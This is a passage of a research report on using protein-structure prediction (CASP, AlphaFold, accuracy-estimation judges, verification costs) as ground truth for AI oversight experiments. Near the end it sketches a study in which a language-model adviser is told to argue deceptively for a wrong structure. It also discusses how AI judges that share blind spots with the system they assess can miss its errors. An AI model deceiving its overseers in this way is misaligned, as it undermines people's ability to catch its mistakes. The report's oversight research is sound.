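CASP's traditional score, GDT_TS, measures how much of the chain is in the right place. A program lays the prediction over the experimental structure and counts the amino acids whose central carbon atoms lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, and the central carbons of neighbouring amino acids are about 3.8 Å apart. The program may shift and turn the prediction to get the highest count at each distance. If P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the resulting percentages,

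GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If 40% of the amino acids are within 1 Å, 70% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 100% within 8 Å, the score is (40 + 70 + 90 + 100) / 4 = 75.

GDT_TS can heavily penalize an error at a protein's hinge. If a prediction gets both halves of a protein exactly right but joins them at the wrong angle, the program can match only one half at a time, so the score is about 50.

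Another score, lDDT, avoids this by comparing distances within each structure. It takes every pair of atoms less than 15 Å apart in the experimental structure, except pairs within the same amino acid. It finds the share of these distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å, and averages the four shares. If two atoms are 10.0 Å apart in the experiment and 11.3 Å apart in the prediction, the 1.3 Å error is within the 2 and 4 Å limits but not the other two. In the hinge example, most pairs lie within one half, so lDDT stays close to its maximum of 1.

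Both scores measure degrees of accuracy. A prediction with a GDT_TS of 75 may be good enough to show what family a protein belongs to but useless for designing a drug. Experimenters who want to measure a judge's false-acceptance rate must therefore choose a cut-off for counting a prediction as correct, and the rate will depend on their choice.

### Where AI is strong and where it is weak

At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 achieved a median GDT_TS of 92.4. Scientists then informally considered a score of about 90 comparable with experiment. AlphaFold 2's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry with another researcher, according to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*. Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved greatly at CASP15 in 2022. The Protein Structure Prediction Center describes the CASP16 results from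 2024 as a sign that performance has plateaued.

AI predictions of single protein chains have little room left to improve. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the best predictions had the right overall fold for every target, and that nearly all groups produced good models of most targets. The remaining errors were mostly in irregular stretches, in fragments cut from longer proteins and in parts that change shape when they bind. An oversight experiment on ordinary single chains would therefore have few badly wrong answers to show its judges.

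*Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as very difficult, and each participating group predicted only about a quarter of those correctly. Many of the difficult targets were antibodies attached to the molecules they recognise. *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* links AlphaFold 2's weakness on such complexes to the lack of an evolutionary signal. The body makes a new antibody within weeks of an infection, so the antibody and its target have no long history of matching mutations.

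RNA, a chain molecule that also folds, is harder for AI to predict than single proteins. According to *Hierarchical breakdown of RNA structure prediction in CASP16*, the best predictions got the overall shape right for a substantial share of single RNAs, but rarely for complexes of several RNAs. CASP's organisers found that deep learning was usually no better than older methods, and that both failed badly when no similar structure was known.

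AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, can also predict where a small molecule, such as a drug, binds to a protein. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites a benchmark on which AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of molecules within 2 Å of their experimental positions, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. But at CASP16, deep learning often fell short of experimental accuracy on this task, especially when few similar complexes were available to learn from. AlphaFold 3 may therefore be less accurate on unfamiliar proteins than the benchmark figure suggests.

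The CASP17 conference opened in Rome on 30 November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single chains and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. The report gives rankings but no accuracy scores. A team can come first in a category that everyone finds hard, so the rankings don't show whether the plateau has ended.

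General-purpose language models are still poor at predicting protein structures. OpenAI tested an internal model on whole structures using TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and usually exceeds 0.5 when two proteins share a fold. The model averaged 0.38, compared with 0.93 for the specialised predictor ESMFold2, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. This gap complicates debate experiments, because specialised predictors cannot argue for the structures they predict, and language models, which can argue, predict them poorly.

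### Errors in the experimental answer

Most structures in the Protein Data Bank come from X-ray crystallography. Crystallographers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and record how the crystal scatters them. From this they calculate a map of electron density, which shows roughly where the atoms are, then fit a model of the protein to the map. Cryo-electron microscopy instead combines many images of frozen molecules into a map. In both methods, parts of the map can be blurred, and whoever builds the model has to guess where those atoms are or leave them out.

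Much as with hidden tests, crystallographers hold back a small share of the X-ray measurements, build the model without them and then calculate how badly the model fits them. This figure, called free R, shows when a model fits only the measurements used to build it. Free R is a single figure for the whole structure, so a mistake in one loop may hardly change it.

At CASP16, predictions agreed less well with experimental structures that had signs of poor quality, such as atoms in physically unlikely arrangements. Yuan and colleagues suggest that disagreement with a good predictor might help find errors in experimental structures. Another possible explanation for the correlation is that proteins that are hard to measure are also hard to predict.

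For one protein from a turkey virus, most predictions showed a spiral where the experimental structure had a flexible loop. The experimental structure came from nuclear magnetic resonance, which measures proteins in solution, and Yuan and colleagues think the spiral may be a shape the protein sometimes adopts. Nobody has tested this. If they are right, a judge who accepted the spiral would lose marks for a defensible verdict.

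A crystal can also change the molecule inside it. *Functional relevance of CASP16 nucleic acid predictions as evaluated by structure providers* lists several RNAs that crystallised only as a complex with an antibody fragment, which researchers add to help crystals form. In another RNA, the pocket that binds a small molecule lies between two neighbouring copies in the crystal, so a prediction for a single RNA could not reproduce the whole pocket. Another RNA has 59 units, but the experiment resolved only 55, so there is no ground truth for the other four.

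Some proteins have more than one correct structure. *Modeling Alternative Conformational States in CASP16* covers targets for which laboratories had determined structures in two or three states. If a laboratory had determined only one of a target's states, a correct prediction of another would look like an error.

The AI being tested may also have influenced the ground truth. X-ray measurements record the strength of the scattered waves but not how their peaks line up, so crystallographers often need a similar structure as a starting point. *AlphaFold two years on* describes many cases in which an AlphaFold prediction served as that starting point, and *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* presents software that automates the process. The danger is limited because a badly wrong prediction won't fit the measurements. But if the electron density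 map is blurred and the crystallographer keeps AlphaFold's version of a loop, any mistake in that loop becomes part of the ground truth.

### Confident predictions compared with the measurements

In *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) avoided part of this problem by comparing predictions directly with electron density maps. They selected 102 good maps calculated using AlphaFold predictions but not the models in the Protein Data Bank, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold.

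Even so, the predictions fitted the maps much less well than the archived models did, with an average correlation of 0.56 compared with 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match. Part of the difference came from predictions that were slightly bent or had whole sections in the wrong place. When the researchers corrected for this, the predictions' average correlation rose to 0.67.

AlphaFold also gives a confidence score for each amino acid. Among amino acids with very high confidence, the median error in the position of the central carbon was 0.6 Å, and 10% were off by more than 2 Å. To see how much of this error could come from the way proteins pack in crystals, Terwilliger and colleagues compared pairs of structures of the same protein that had crystallised in different arrangements. The median difference within these pairs was only 0.3 Å.

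They did the same for side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another and often do the chemical work:

| | AlphaFold compared with a crystal structure | Two crystal structures of the same protein |
|---|---|---|
| Side chains in a clearly different position | 20% | 6% |
| Side chains incompatible with the measurements | 7% | 2% |

The AlphaFold figures cover amino acids predicted with moderate to high confidence. The true error rate is probably between 7% and 20%, because some of the differences fall where the map is unclear. AlphaFold did no better on the amino acids that the original publications considered important enough to discuss by name. Of these 733 amino acids, 53 (again 7%) had side chains that were incompatible with the measurements.

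These results concern an older version of AlphaFold, which did not account for bound molecules. They also suggest that oversight experiments should ask judges about large errors, or discard cases close to the cut-off. A 5 Å difference between prediction and experiment in a well-resolved part of a structure is almost certainly a prediction error, but a 0.5 Å difference could come from the crystal.

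### Altered proteins and unchanged predictions

A predictor can get natural proteins right by recognising patterns, without representing the forces that hold a protein together. Masters and colleagues tested this by ruining the places where small molecules bind. One of their examples was CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the amino acids around ATP in three ways:

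- They replaced all of them with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removed nearly everything that held ATP in place.
- They replaced all of them with phenylalanine, whose bulky ring should fill the pocket and push ATP out.
- They replaced each with an amino acid of very different size or chemistry.

AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs mostly kept ATP in or near its original position. Some predictions with the bulky replacements had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. CDK2 with ATP was in the training data, but three of the four programs also kept an inhibitor in place in a complex that was not.

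Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes. Where its confidence was high, it placed the molecule correctly in 78% of the unaltered proteins. After the alterations, it still placed the molecule in the original position in 42% to 52% of cases, depending on the type of change.

No laboratory made these altered proteins, so the claim that the predictions are wrong rests on chemical reasoning rather than measurement. The programs also have to put the molecule somewhere, because they can't report that it doesn't bind. The glycine version leaves an empty pocket, so leaving ATP there is not absurd. Leaving it there is much harder to justify in the phenylalanine version, where bulky side chains fill the pocket.

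In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) replaced amino acids across 200 whole proteins, choosing replacements that should do the most damage. Even with 40% of the amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same fold for single chains. They compared each prediction with AlphaFold's own prediction for the original sequence, so the result shows that the output barely changed, but not how the real altered protein would fold. Natural proteins can also share a fold when most of their amino acids differ, but evolution has removed the harmful changes from those proteins.

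Feldman and colleagues' results on 15 fold-switching proteins are more convincing. Experiments had already shown which changes cause these proteins to adopt another shape, but when they made such changes, AlphaFold 3 mostly still predicted the original shape. In a related test described in the review *AlphaFold3*, the program predicted the alternative fold for only seven of 92 fold-switching proteins.

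CASP16 included a similar case in which the structure had been measured by experiment. The target was a piece of a bird virus protein that the laboratory had cut short. In the experimental structure, the end of the piece folds back and joins a flat sheet, but most predictions showed it sticking out as a long spiral. Yuan and colleagues think the cut caused the end to fold back, and research on related viruses supports this explanation. A few predictions were right, including four of the five from one group, so it was possible for current methods to predict the fold correctly.

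Altered proteins would suit an oversight experiment because they can cause a predictor with an excellent record to make confident mistakes. In other cases, someone would first have to make the protein and measure it.

### Testing designed proteins in the laboratory

For proteins that AI has designed, laboratories can run a simpler check by testing whether the protein attaches to its intended target. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported such tests, which OpenAI ran with the company Onava. In the main experiment, GPT-6.2 wrote code that generated shapes for minibinders, small proteins meant to attach to a chosen spot on a larger protein. A specialised model then proposed the amino acid sequences, and other specialised models helped choose which designs to make.

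Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the results for this and several other design tasks:

| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| New minibinders for five targets | 322 | 35 | 11% |
| New sequences for known minibinders, target MDM2 | 88 | 75 | 85% |
| The same, target VEGF-A | 42 | 26 | 62% |
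| The same, target PD-1 | 59 | 8 | 14% |
| Sequences for three new minibinder shapes | 107 | 14 | 13% |
| New binding loops for six small antibodies | 182 | 128 | 70% |
| Fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 | 66% |

The rates are highest where the AI started from a protein already known to bind. Among the new minibinders, 18 of the 35 successes were for one target and only one was for another. OpenAI acknowledges that the original study of RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, reported higher success rates, but points out that rates depend on how strictly researchers filter designs before testing and what they count as binding. All of these figures come from an OpenAI preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed.

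A binding test establishes less than an experimentally determined structure does. A protein may bind with a different shape from the one the AI designed, or attach at the wrong spot. It may also bind to many things, which would be a false acceptance unless the laboratory tests it on other proteins too. If a good design fails because the cells meant to produce it made too little, the test gives a false rejection.

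The main experiment produced 287 failures from an AI that was trying to succeed, far more than most CASP-based experiments could. An experimenter could show judges the designs and ask which would bind. Accuracy would be a misleading score, since a judge who rejected every design would be right 89% of the time.

### What a structure costs

To determine a structure, a laboratory has to purify the protein, find conditions in which it crystallises (if the method needs crystals) and work out the arrangement of its atoms, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains. This may take weeks, or years if the protein is difficult. To estimate the cost of replacing its collection, the Protein Data Bank's US branch assumed an average of about $100,000 per structure.

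At that price, an oversight experiment could not afford to determine many structures to check answers against. Suppose a judge accepts about 40% of wrong answers, and the experimenters want to measure this rate to within ten percentage points. They need about 90 wrong answers. If the AI is wrong on one target in five, they need 450 structures, which would cost $45 million.

CASP avoids the expense by using structures that laboratories are determining anyway, but this limits the number of targets. Partway through the 2026 season, the Protein Structure Prediction Center's *CASP17 in numbers* (2026) listed 31 protein targets, 35 RNA targets and five that combined proteins with RNA or DNA. Groups had submitted 25,945 predictions for them. The effective sample is smaller than that, because all the predictions for one target are scored against the same experimental structure, and many groups build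 on AlphaFold and so tend to make the same mistakes.

By then the organisers had released 19 protein complexes for the stage in which predictors know how many copies of each chain there are. If a third of these are as hard as the difficult ones at CASP16, and an AI gets a quarter of the hard ones right, it will get about five wrong. A judge who accepts two of those five has a measured false-acceptance rate of 40%, but the true rate could be from about 5% to 85%.

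The Protein Data Bank offers a larger supply of test cases. It adds more than 10,000 structures a year and publishes the sequences of new entries a few days before the structures. CAMEO, a continuous benchmark for structure predictors, uses this gap to collect predictions every week, and judges could record their verdicts in the same few days. Many new entries are close relatives of proteins already in the archive, or the same protein with a different drug attached, so only a fraction would give the AI much chance of being wrong.

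## Judging predicted structures before the experimental answer is known

Since 2006, CASP has run an accuracy-estimation category in which teams receive predicted structures and estimate how close each one is to an experimental structure they haven't seen. Assessors score the estimates once they have the experimental structure. The contest has the form of an oversight experiment with withheld ground truth, except that almost all of the judges of the predictions are computer programs. According to *New prediction categories in CASP15*, more than 70 methods took part in 2020.

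### What the judges have to do

In 2022, CASP15 moved the category from single chains, which AlphaFold 2 had made fairly easy, to complexes. Judges scored each structure's overall shape and could also score its interfaces, the surfaces where chains touch. In another task, they rated individual amino acids at the interfaces. In *CASP15 EMA*, Studer, Tauriello and Schwede analysed the scores for 10,472 structures of 40 complexes.

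CASP16 repeated these tasks and added one in which judges had to pick the best five structures for each target from a large set of candidates. Researchers produced about 8,040 candidates for most targets using MassiveFold, software that runs AlphaFold 2 many times with varied settings.

Fadini, Studer and Read (2025), in *Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, explain the scoring. One measure is the correlation between a judge's scores and the actual accuracy of the structures. Another is the loss from choosing the wrong one:

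loss = accuracy of the best structure available − accuracy of the judge's favourite

If the best structure has a TM-score of 0.95 and the judge's favourite has 0.70, the loss is 0.25.

A judge can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The program EnQA picked the best structure for a complex of human haemoglobin and a nanobody (a small antibody fragment), so its loss was zero, but its correlation was −0.01.

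Neither measure shows how often a judge would accept a bad structure. A judge who scores three structures 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 has a perfect correlation even if their true scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The loss is also zero, because the judge picked the best of the three. The CASP16 ranking for overall shape left out complexes for which no structure reached a TM-score of 0.6, so a judge got no credit for recognising that every candidate was wrong.

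### Agreement and separate scoring

The simplest way to judge predicted structures is to compare each one with all the others for the same target and pick the one that resembles them most. This works when predictors make different mistakes, because then only the correct structures look alike. CASP's assessors run a basic version of this method as a baseline, and it ranked near the top in CASP15 and CASP16.

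Five of the competing teams describe their methods in *Highlights of Model Quality Assessment in CASP16* (Fadini, Adiyaman and colleagues, 2025). They report an average correlation of 0.76 between the baseline's scores and the actual accuracy of whole complexes. DeepUMQA-X, a more elaborate program that combines agreement with neural networks, reached 0.64. The baseline's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the structures, was lower at 0.51, so the baseline may be better at separating good clusters of structures from bad ones than at finding the best structure within a cluster.

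A biologist with only one prediction can't judge it by its agreement with others. Some methods instead generate their own reference structures and compare the prediction with those. One such method, MIEnsembles-Server, came first in CASP16 at judging overall shape.

Other programs assess each structure in isolation, checking, for instance, whether its atoms overlap or its hydrogen bonds resemble those in known proteins. The best such program came sixth of 15 at judging local accuracy at interfaces, behind four programs that used agreement and one that made its own references. Programs that assess structures in isolation can also fail on unfamiliar kinds of structure. One of them, VoroIF, had done very well in CASP15, so a team used it in CASP16 to shortlist MassiveFold structures. For several targets, the structures it ranked highest had chains that ran into each other.

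### AlphaFold's confidence in its own predictions

AlphaFold also estimates the accuracy of its own structures. Its developers trained it on proteins with known structures to predict the lDDT score of each amino acid in its output. This estimate, called pLDDT, runs from 0 to 100. A pLDDT of 90 for an amino acid is a prediction that about 90% of the distances between that amino acid and its surroundings are right, averaged over the four lDDT tolerances.

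A predicted structure can have high pLDDT everywhere and still be wrong as a whole. For example, AlphaFold may get both halves of a hinged protein right but the angle between them wrong. Predicted aligned error (PAE) helps detect such mistakes. For each pair of amino acids, PAE is AlphaFold's estimate of how far the second would be from its true position, in ångströms, if the predicted and true structures were aligned at the first. For the hinged protein, PAE should be low within each half and high between the halves. AlphaFold summarises the same error estimates in two scores, pTM for the whole structure and ipTM for the way its chains fit together.

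For single chains, pLDDT is a useful guide, but the comparison with electron density maps showed that even very confident predictions can be wrong in places. AlphaFold 3's confidence estimates seem better than AlphaFold 2's. When Fadini, Studer and Read measured the gap between predicted and actual lDDT, the best results all came from teams that used AlphaFold 3.

The CASP16 assessors tested PAE only indirectly, through pTM and ipTM, and the results for complexes are mixed. For complexes made of different kinds of chains, selecting by these scores gave better structures from the MassiveFold pool than the outside judges chose. The scores were much less reliable for antibodies. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* describes a test in which the assessors used AlphaFold 3 to generate 5,000 structures for each of eight complexes of an antibody or nanobody with its target. These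 structures included a decent one for five of the eight complexes, but selecting by ipTM found one for only two.

The table compares typical losses in CASP16, all on scales from 0 to 1. The single-chain and interface figures are medians from *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025). The overall-shape figures are averages reported by the team that built both programs. QS-score measures how many contacts between chains the prediction shares with the experiment.

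| Task | Judge | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best single chain from the MassiveFold pool | AlphaFold 2's own confidence | 0.02 (lDDT) |
| | One of the best outside programs | 0.05 (lDDT) |
| Choose the complex with the best interfaces | Agreement baseline | about 0.1 (QS-score) |
| | ModFOLDdock2, which combines 12 methods | slightly more |
| Choose the complex with the best overall shape | MULTICOM_LLM, mostly agreement | 0.123 (TM-score) |
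| | MULTICOM_GATE, agreement plus features of each structure | 0.122 (TM-score) |

Despite its name, MULTICOM_LLM did not use a language model to judge the structures. *Combining Pairwise Structural Similarity and Deep Learning Interface* reports that the same laboratory's entry won this task at CASP15 with an average loss of 0.14. Progress has therefore been slow, although the targets were different.

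AlphaFold's lead on single chains depends on how it is measured. Fadini, Studer and Read combined several accuracy measures, counted all five picks, and found that most outside judges beat AlphaFold's confidence scores on this task. Kryshtafovych and colleagues counted only the first pick, on 24 targets where the choice made a real difference, and scored it by lDDT, the measure that pLDDT is designed to predict.

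### When the predictions share an error

Agreement fails when most of the predictions are wrong in the same way. Suppose that 60 of 100 structures share one wrong shape and the other 40 are right. Structures in the same group have a similarity of 0.9, and structures in different groups have a similarity of 0.3. The average similarity to the other 99 structures is then

wrong shape: (59 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.3) / 99 ≈ 0.66

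right shape: (39 × 0.9 + 60 × 0.3) / 99 ≈ 0.54

The judge therefore picks a wrong structure. If the proportions were reversed, it would pick a right one.

This happened at CASP16 with a bacterial toxin made of two identical chains. The largest cluster consisted of similar, poor structures, and MULTICOM_LLM chose one of them, which resulted in a loss of 0.635. On another target, where 58% of the structures were good, the same method picked the best one.

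Many of the toxin predictions probably failed for the same reason, which is that so many teams relied on AlphaFold. The Protein Data Bank already held a related toxin that shares 36% of its amino acids with this one and whose two chains pair in much the same way. But AlphaFold uses known structures only as templates for single chains, not for how chains fit together. Its predictions scored close to zero on DockQ, a measure of interface accuracy from 0 to 1. The best submission scored 0.56, and the top three came from teams that used docking, an older technique that tries many ways of fitting two chains together and scores the contacts.

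Judges that make their own references can inherit the same weaknesses. MIEnsembles-Server used an AlphaFold-based program to generate references for a viral spike protein that has an open and a closed form. The program produced the correct form, but AlphaFold's confidence score ranked it too low to be one of the five references. MIEnsembles-Server then chose a structure with a TM-score of 0.377, although one with 0.979 was available.

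MULTICOM_GATE samples evenly from clusters of different sizes to keep large clusters from dominating. This cut the loss for one nanobody complex from 0.377 to 0.003. But its loss on the haemoglobin complex was 0.284, compared with zero for EnQA, and on average it did no better than MULTICOM_LLM.

No selection method can help if every candidate is wrong. For another nanobody complex, none of the structures from the CASP16 teams, MassiveFold or AlphaFold 3 was acceptable, although AlphaFold 3 alone had generated 5,000. The real nanobody touches its target over a small area, but the predictions tended to have a larger contact area in the wrong place. Agreement among many answers is weak evidence that they are right if they come from the same program. Agreement among AI judges is also weak evidence if they share blind spots with the AI whose text they assess.

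### Human experts and automatic servers

CASP distinguishes servers, which must work without human help, from expert groups, which may intervene. In 2026, 195 expert groups and 74 servers registered. The comparison between them has never been entirely fair. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* reports that under the 2020 rules, servers had 72 hours and could not see other predictions, while expert groups usually had two weeks and could study the servers' submissions before submitting their own.

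Experts clearly outperformed servers on complexes in 2022. *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server* reports total scores of 35.4 for the winning group, 25.0 for the best server, which came fourth, and 12.3 for AlphaFold 2's standard program for complexes. The totals add up how far each group was above average on each target.

By 2024 much of this lead had gone. A server from the Yang laboratory had the best average accuracy of any group on single chains, and the best score on one measure of interface accuracy. For the human protein LRRK2, the server used a trick that once needed an expert, modelling only the 154 amino acids around the site where the protein's partner binds. The interface scored above 0.75 on DockQ, compared with about 0.4 when the laboratory modelled the whole protein.

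Experts still did better on antibodies. The expert group kozakovvajda produced acceptable structures for five of the eight antibody and nanobody complexes, while ClusPro, a server from the same laboratory, managed three. With eight targets, a difference of two could easily be chance. The group used AlphaFold to make varied structures of the separate proteins, then a docking program to try billions of ways of fitting them together. The group then refined the most promising fits with physical simulation and AlphaFold, and ranked the results by AlphaFold's confidence. *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16* reports that servers also trailed human-guided work on RNA and DNA, though they had improved enough to beat the closest known structures on average.

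These successes are weak evidence of whether people can recognise a wrong structure, because the experts mostly improved the search for candidates and programs often made the final choice. Even in the accuracy-estimation category, a "human" entry could be almost entirely automatic. GuijunLab-Human and GuijunLab-QA differed mainly in that one used the top 50% of structures as references and the other the top 25%. Another team submitted its selections from the MassiveFold pool by hand, missed several deadlines and had no time to look at the structures.

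### What is missing for an oversight experiment

A CASP judge receives atomic positions, sometimes with confidence scores, but no argument for the structure. The contest therefore can't show whether an explanation would help or mislead a judge. AlphaFold's developers trained it to match experiments and estimate its own errors, not to win a judge's approval, so training didn't reward it for hiding mistakes. But if AlphaFold overrates a few of its 8,040 structures by chance, choosing the one with the highest confidence will tend to select one of those.

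The judges are also rarely weaker than the predictor or independent of it. Many of the best CASP16 judges used AlphaFold's structures or confidence scores, and Fadini, Studer and Read found little evidence that teams had changed those scores with their own methods. They recommend that future rounds release the structures in two stages. If a judge's score for a structure changes once the rest are released, the judge must be relying on agreement between structures.

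A judge built from the same model can still be useful. A group called PEZYFoldings put its best structure first for 58% of complexes, compared with 25% for AlphaFold 3 and 20% for random choice among five. It had retrained AlphaFold 2 to refine finished structures and give new confidence scores. If s is the similarity between the original and the refined structure, from 0 to 1, the final score is

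(1 − s) × original confidence + s × new confidence

With an original confidence of 90, a new confidence of 60 and s = 0.8, the result is 18 + 48 = 66. The correction is weakest when the refined structure differs most from the original, which is worrying in a judge meant to catch large errors. PEZYFoldings did not enter the accuracy-estimation category, so nobody knows how well its method would work on other groups' structures.

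### A sketch with an adviser that may mislead

An experiment could add arguments and deception to the CASP contest by using a language model as an adviser. The following is a sketch of such an experiment:

1. For each complex, the experimenters choose one structure with accurate interfaces and one with badly wrong interfaces, with similar AlphaFold confidence scores where possible. In some trials both are wrong.
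2. They tell the adviser how accurate each structure is and randomly instruct it to recommend a good one or a bad one. In trials with two wrong structures, an honest adviser says so.
3. The judge, a biology student or a weaker model, sees both structures and the adviser's argument. The judge can check a few claims, for example by measuring a distance or looking up a related protein.
4. The judge accepts one structure or rejects both.
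5. Other judges decide without advice, with only the confidence scores, or after hearing a second adviser argue against the first.

The experimenters have to give the adviser the answer because language models are poor at predicting structures. The adviser's advantage is then in knowledge rather than skill, and an honest adviser may know which structure is right without being able to give a good reason. The bacterial toxin would make a better test than most. An honest adviser could point to the related toxin, and the judge could look up how its chains pair. A dishonest adviser could defend the wrong structure by truthfully saying that most predictions agree on it.

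*PSBench* (2025) offers suitable material, with 12,904 scored structures of 39 complexes from CASP16. The number of complexes, not the number of structures, limits the precision of the results. If judges accepted the bad recommendation for 40% of the 39 complexes, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points. Adding the 40 complexes from CASP15 would reduce it to about 11.

The experimental structures for these complexes are now public, so a language model acting as judge might remember them. Experimenters could avoid this by using new Protein Data Bank entries and collecting the judges' verdicts before the structures are released, but then they couldn't tell the adviser which prediction was right. They could still instruct it to recommend the prediction it considered worse, and check after the release whether that prediction was in fact worse.

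## How the domains compare in ground truth and cost

Checking an answer costs from a few cents, for running a program's tests, to about $100,000, for determining a new protein structure. The domains also differ in what passing the check establishes, how long the check takes and how many unseen tasks remain.

| Domain | A pass establishes | Causes of false acceptance | Causes of false rejection | Delay until the verdict | Cost per verdict | Qualified judge | Supply of unseen tasks |
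|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates | The object or refutation meets the specification | Rounding, lenient scoring programs, wrong specifications | Hand-written checkers that miss valid solutions | Usually seconds to hours | Usually cents | Mathematician, $53–74 an hour | Unlimited for generated formulas, small for open problems |
| Lean proofs | The formal statement is a theorem | Mistranslated statements, kernel bugs | Gaps in Mathlib, provers that give up, version changes | Minutes to check, hours to weeks to write | $5 to $10,000, including the writing | Lean specialist, $95 an hour | New theorems every month, but provers can't settle all of them |
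| Written proofs, formalised later | Referees found no serious error, and later that the theorem is true | Overlooked errors, Lean versions that repair the argument | Mistaken referees, failed formalisation | Days for referees, often weeks for Lean | About $1,200 for referees, plus the Lean proof | Mathematician in the right field, $53–95 an hour | About ten problems per First Proof batch |
| Code with hidden tests | The output is right on the tested inputs | Rare faults, programs fitted to the tests | Tests that require unstated details | Seconds to minutes | Cents | Student programmer, up to $9 per ten-minute verdict | New contest problems appear regularly |
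| Protein structures | The prediction matches the measured structure to within a cut-off | Errors in the experimental model, lenient cut-offs | Other valid shapes, effects of the crystal | Days before a planned release, otherwise weeks to years | Nothing extra for a planned release, about $100,000 for a new structure | Biologist, perhaps $111 an hour | More than 10,000 a year, many of them close to known structures |

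### What a verdict costs

Most of the hourly rates come from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models. Its listing *Formal Methods (Lean 4) Expert* advertises work reviewing AI proofs at $95 an hour, and its listing *Mathematicians* offers $53 to $74. The few people who know the field of a particular open problem may want more.

Expert time is also getting more expensive. In January, Fortune (2026) gave Mercor's average rate as $86 an hour. Later in the year, *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, on the Swedish news site Dagens PS, put it at $111. The article also reports a claim by Mercor's chief executive that AI companies want three to four times as many experts as Mercor can supply. The table uses the $111 average for biologists because Mercor's advertisements for mathematicians are a poor guide to biologists' pay.

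The figure for refereeing a written proof is an estimate based on First Proof's much more formal second round. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava et al., 2026) reports that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard for two days in June to grade 39 AI proofs, with two or three referees for each. If everyone worked eight hours a day, the grading took 480 hours, or about 12 hours per proof. At $95 an hour, each proof would have cost about $1,200 in expert time.

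Even at that price, the referees did not always agree. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turned the 39 graded proofs into a test for AI graders. It dropped one of the four AI systems, whose proofs were full of errors, and then every proof on which the referees disagreed. Only 16 proofs remained, so the referees had disagreed on nearly half of those from the other three systems. The 16 are more reliable as ground truth, but probably also easier to judge.

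AI graders would be far cheaper. In *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of proofs in theoretical computer science, three copies of GPT-5.5 vote on each proof. An author reviewed ten accepted proofs and found all ten correct, but ten is too few to rule out a high error rate. If 26% of all accepted proofs were wrong, a random ten would still contain no wrong ones about 5% of the time. The review also covered only accepted proofs, so it doesn't measure how many correct proofs the graders rejected.

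Cost estimates for Lean proofs vary widely because they cover different jobs. *Beyond the Library* estimates that it spent an average of about $5 per problem using a $200 software subscription. *Automatic Textbook Formalization* (2026) spent $100,000 in a week formalizing 340 definitions and theorems from a graduate textbook, or about $294 each. The $10,000 in the table is GPT-6 Astra's approximate cost per solved problem on FrontierMath Erdős, including the cost of failures.

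None of these prices includes the work of confirming what the Lean statements mean, which still requires a person who reads Lean. *EconCSLib* (2026) presents Lean versions of 24 papers in economics and computation, four of them partial, in almost a million lines of code. AI judges have approved the translations, but the "expensive" human check is unfinished.

*Paper2Lean* (2026) translated 20 papers on mathematical optimisation, and experts found 473 of 494 items faithful to the source, an error rate of about 4%. If a theorem relies on ten such items and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is unfaithful is 1 − (473/494)¹⁰, or about 35%, though not every discrepancy would make the theorem wrong or trivial. The problem may be much worse in other collections. *SaltBench* (2026) mentions an earlier paper that flagged 80 of the 161 specifications in CLEVER, a benchmark of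 programming tasks in Lean.

### Correct answers that a checker refuses

Adding a second checker reduces false acceptance but can increase false rejection. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"*, the official Lean kernel accepts the Navier–Stokes and Euler file after 11.2 minutes. But the arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* shows that lean4lean rejects the same file. The arena doesn't give the reason, but it lists the file as one that should pass and notes that lean4lean is sensitive to the version of Lean it was built with, so this is probably a false rejection. Lean4lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test set, but also seven of the 150 valid ones. Kiota, another independent kernel, accepts all of Mathlib but gives no verdict on the Navier–Stokes and Euler file, according to the arena's *Checker "kiota"*.

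Software updates can also change a checker's verdicts. *SaltBench* ran 15 reference proofs through Verus, a tool that verifies Rust programs. All 15 passed under the release that came with the benchmark, but five failed under the current release. Experimenters should therefore fix the checker's version and test it on known correct answers before collecting any verdicts.

### What a faulty checker does to the result

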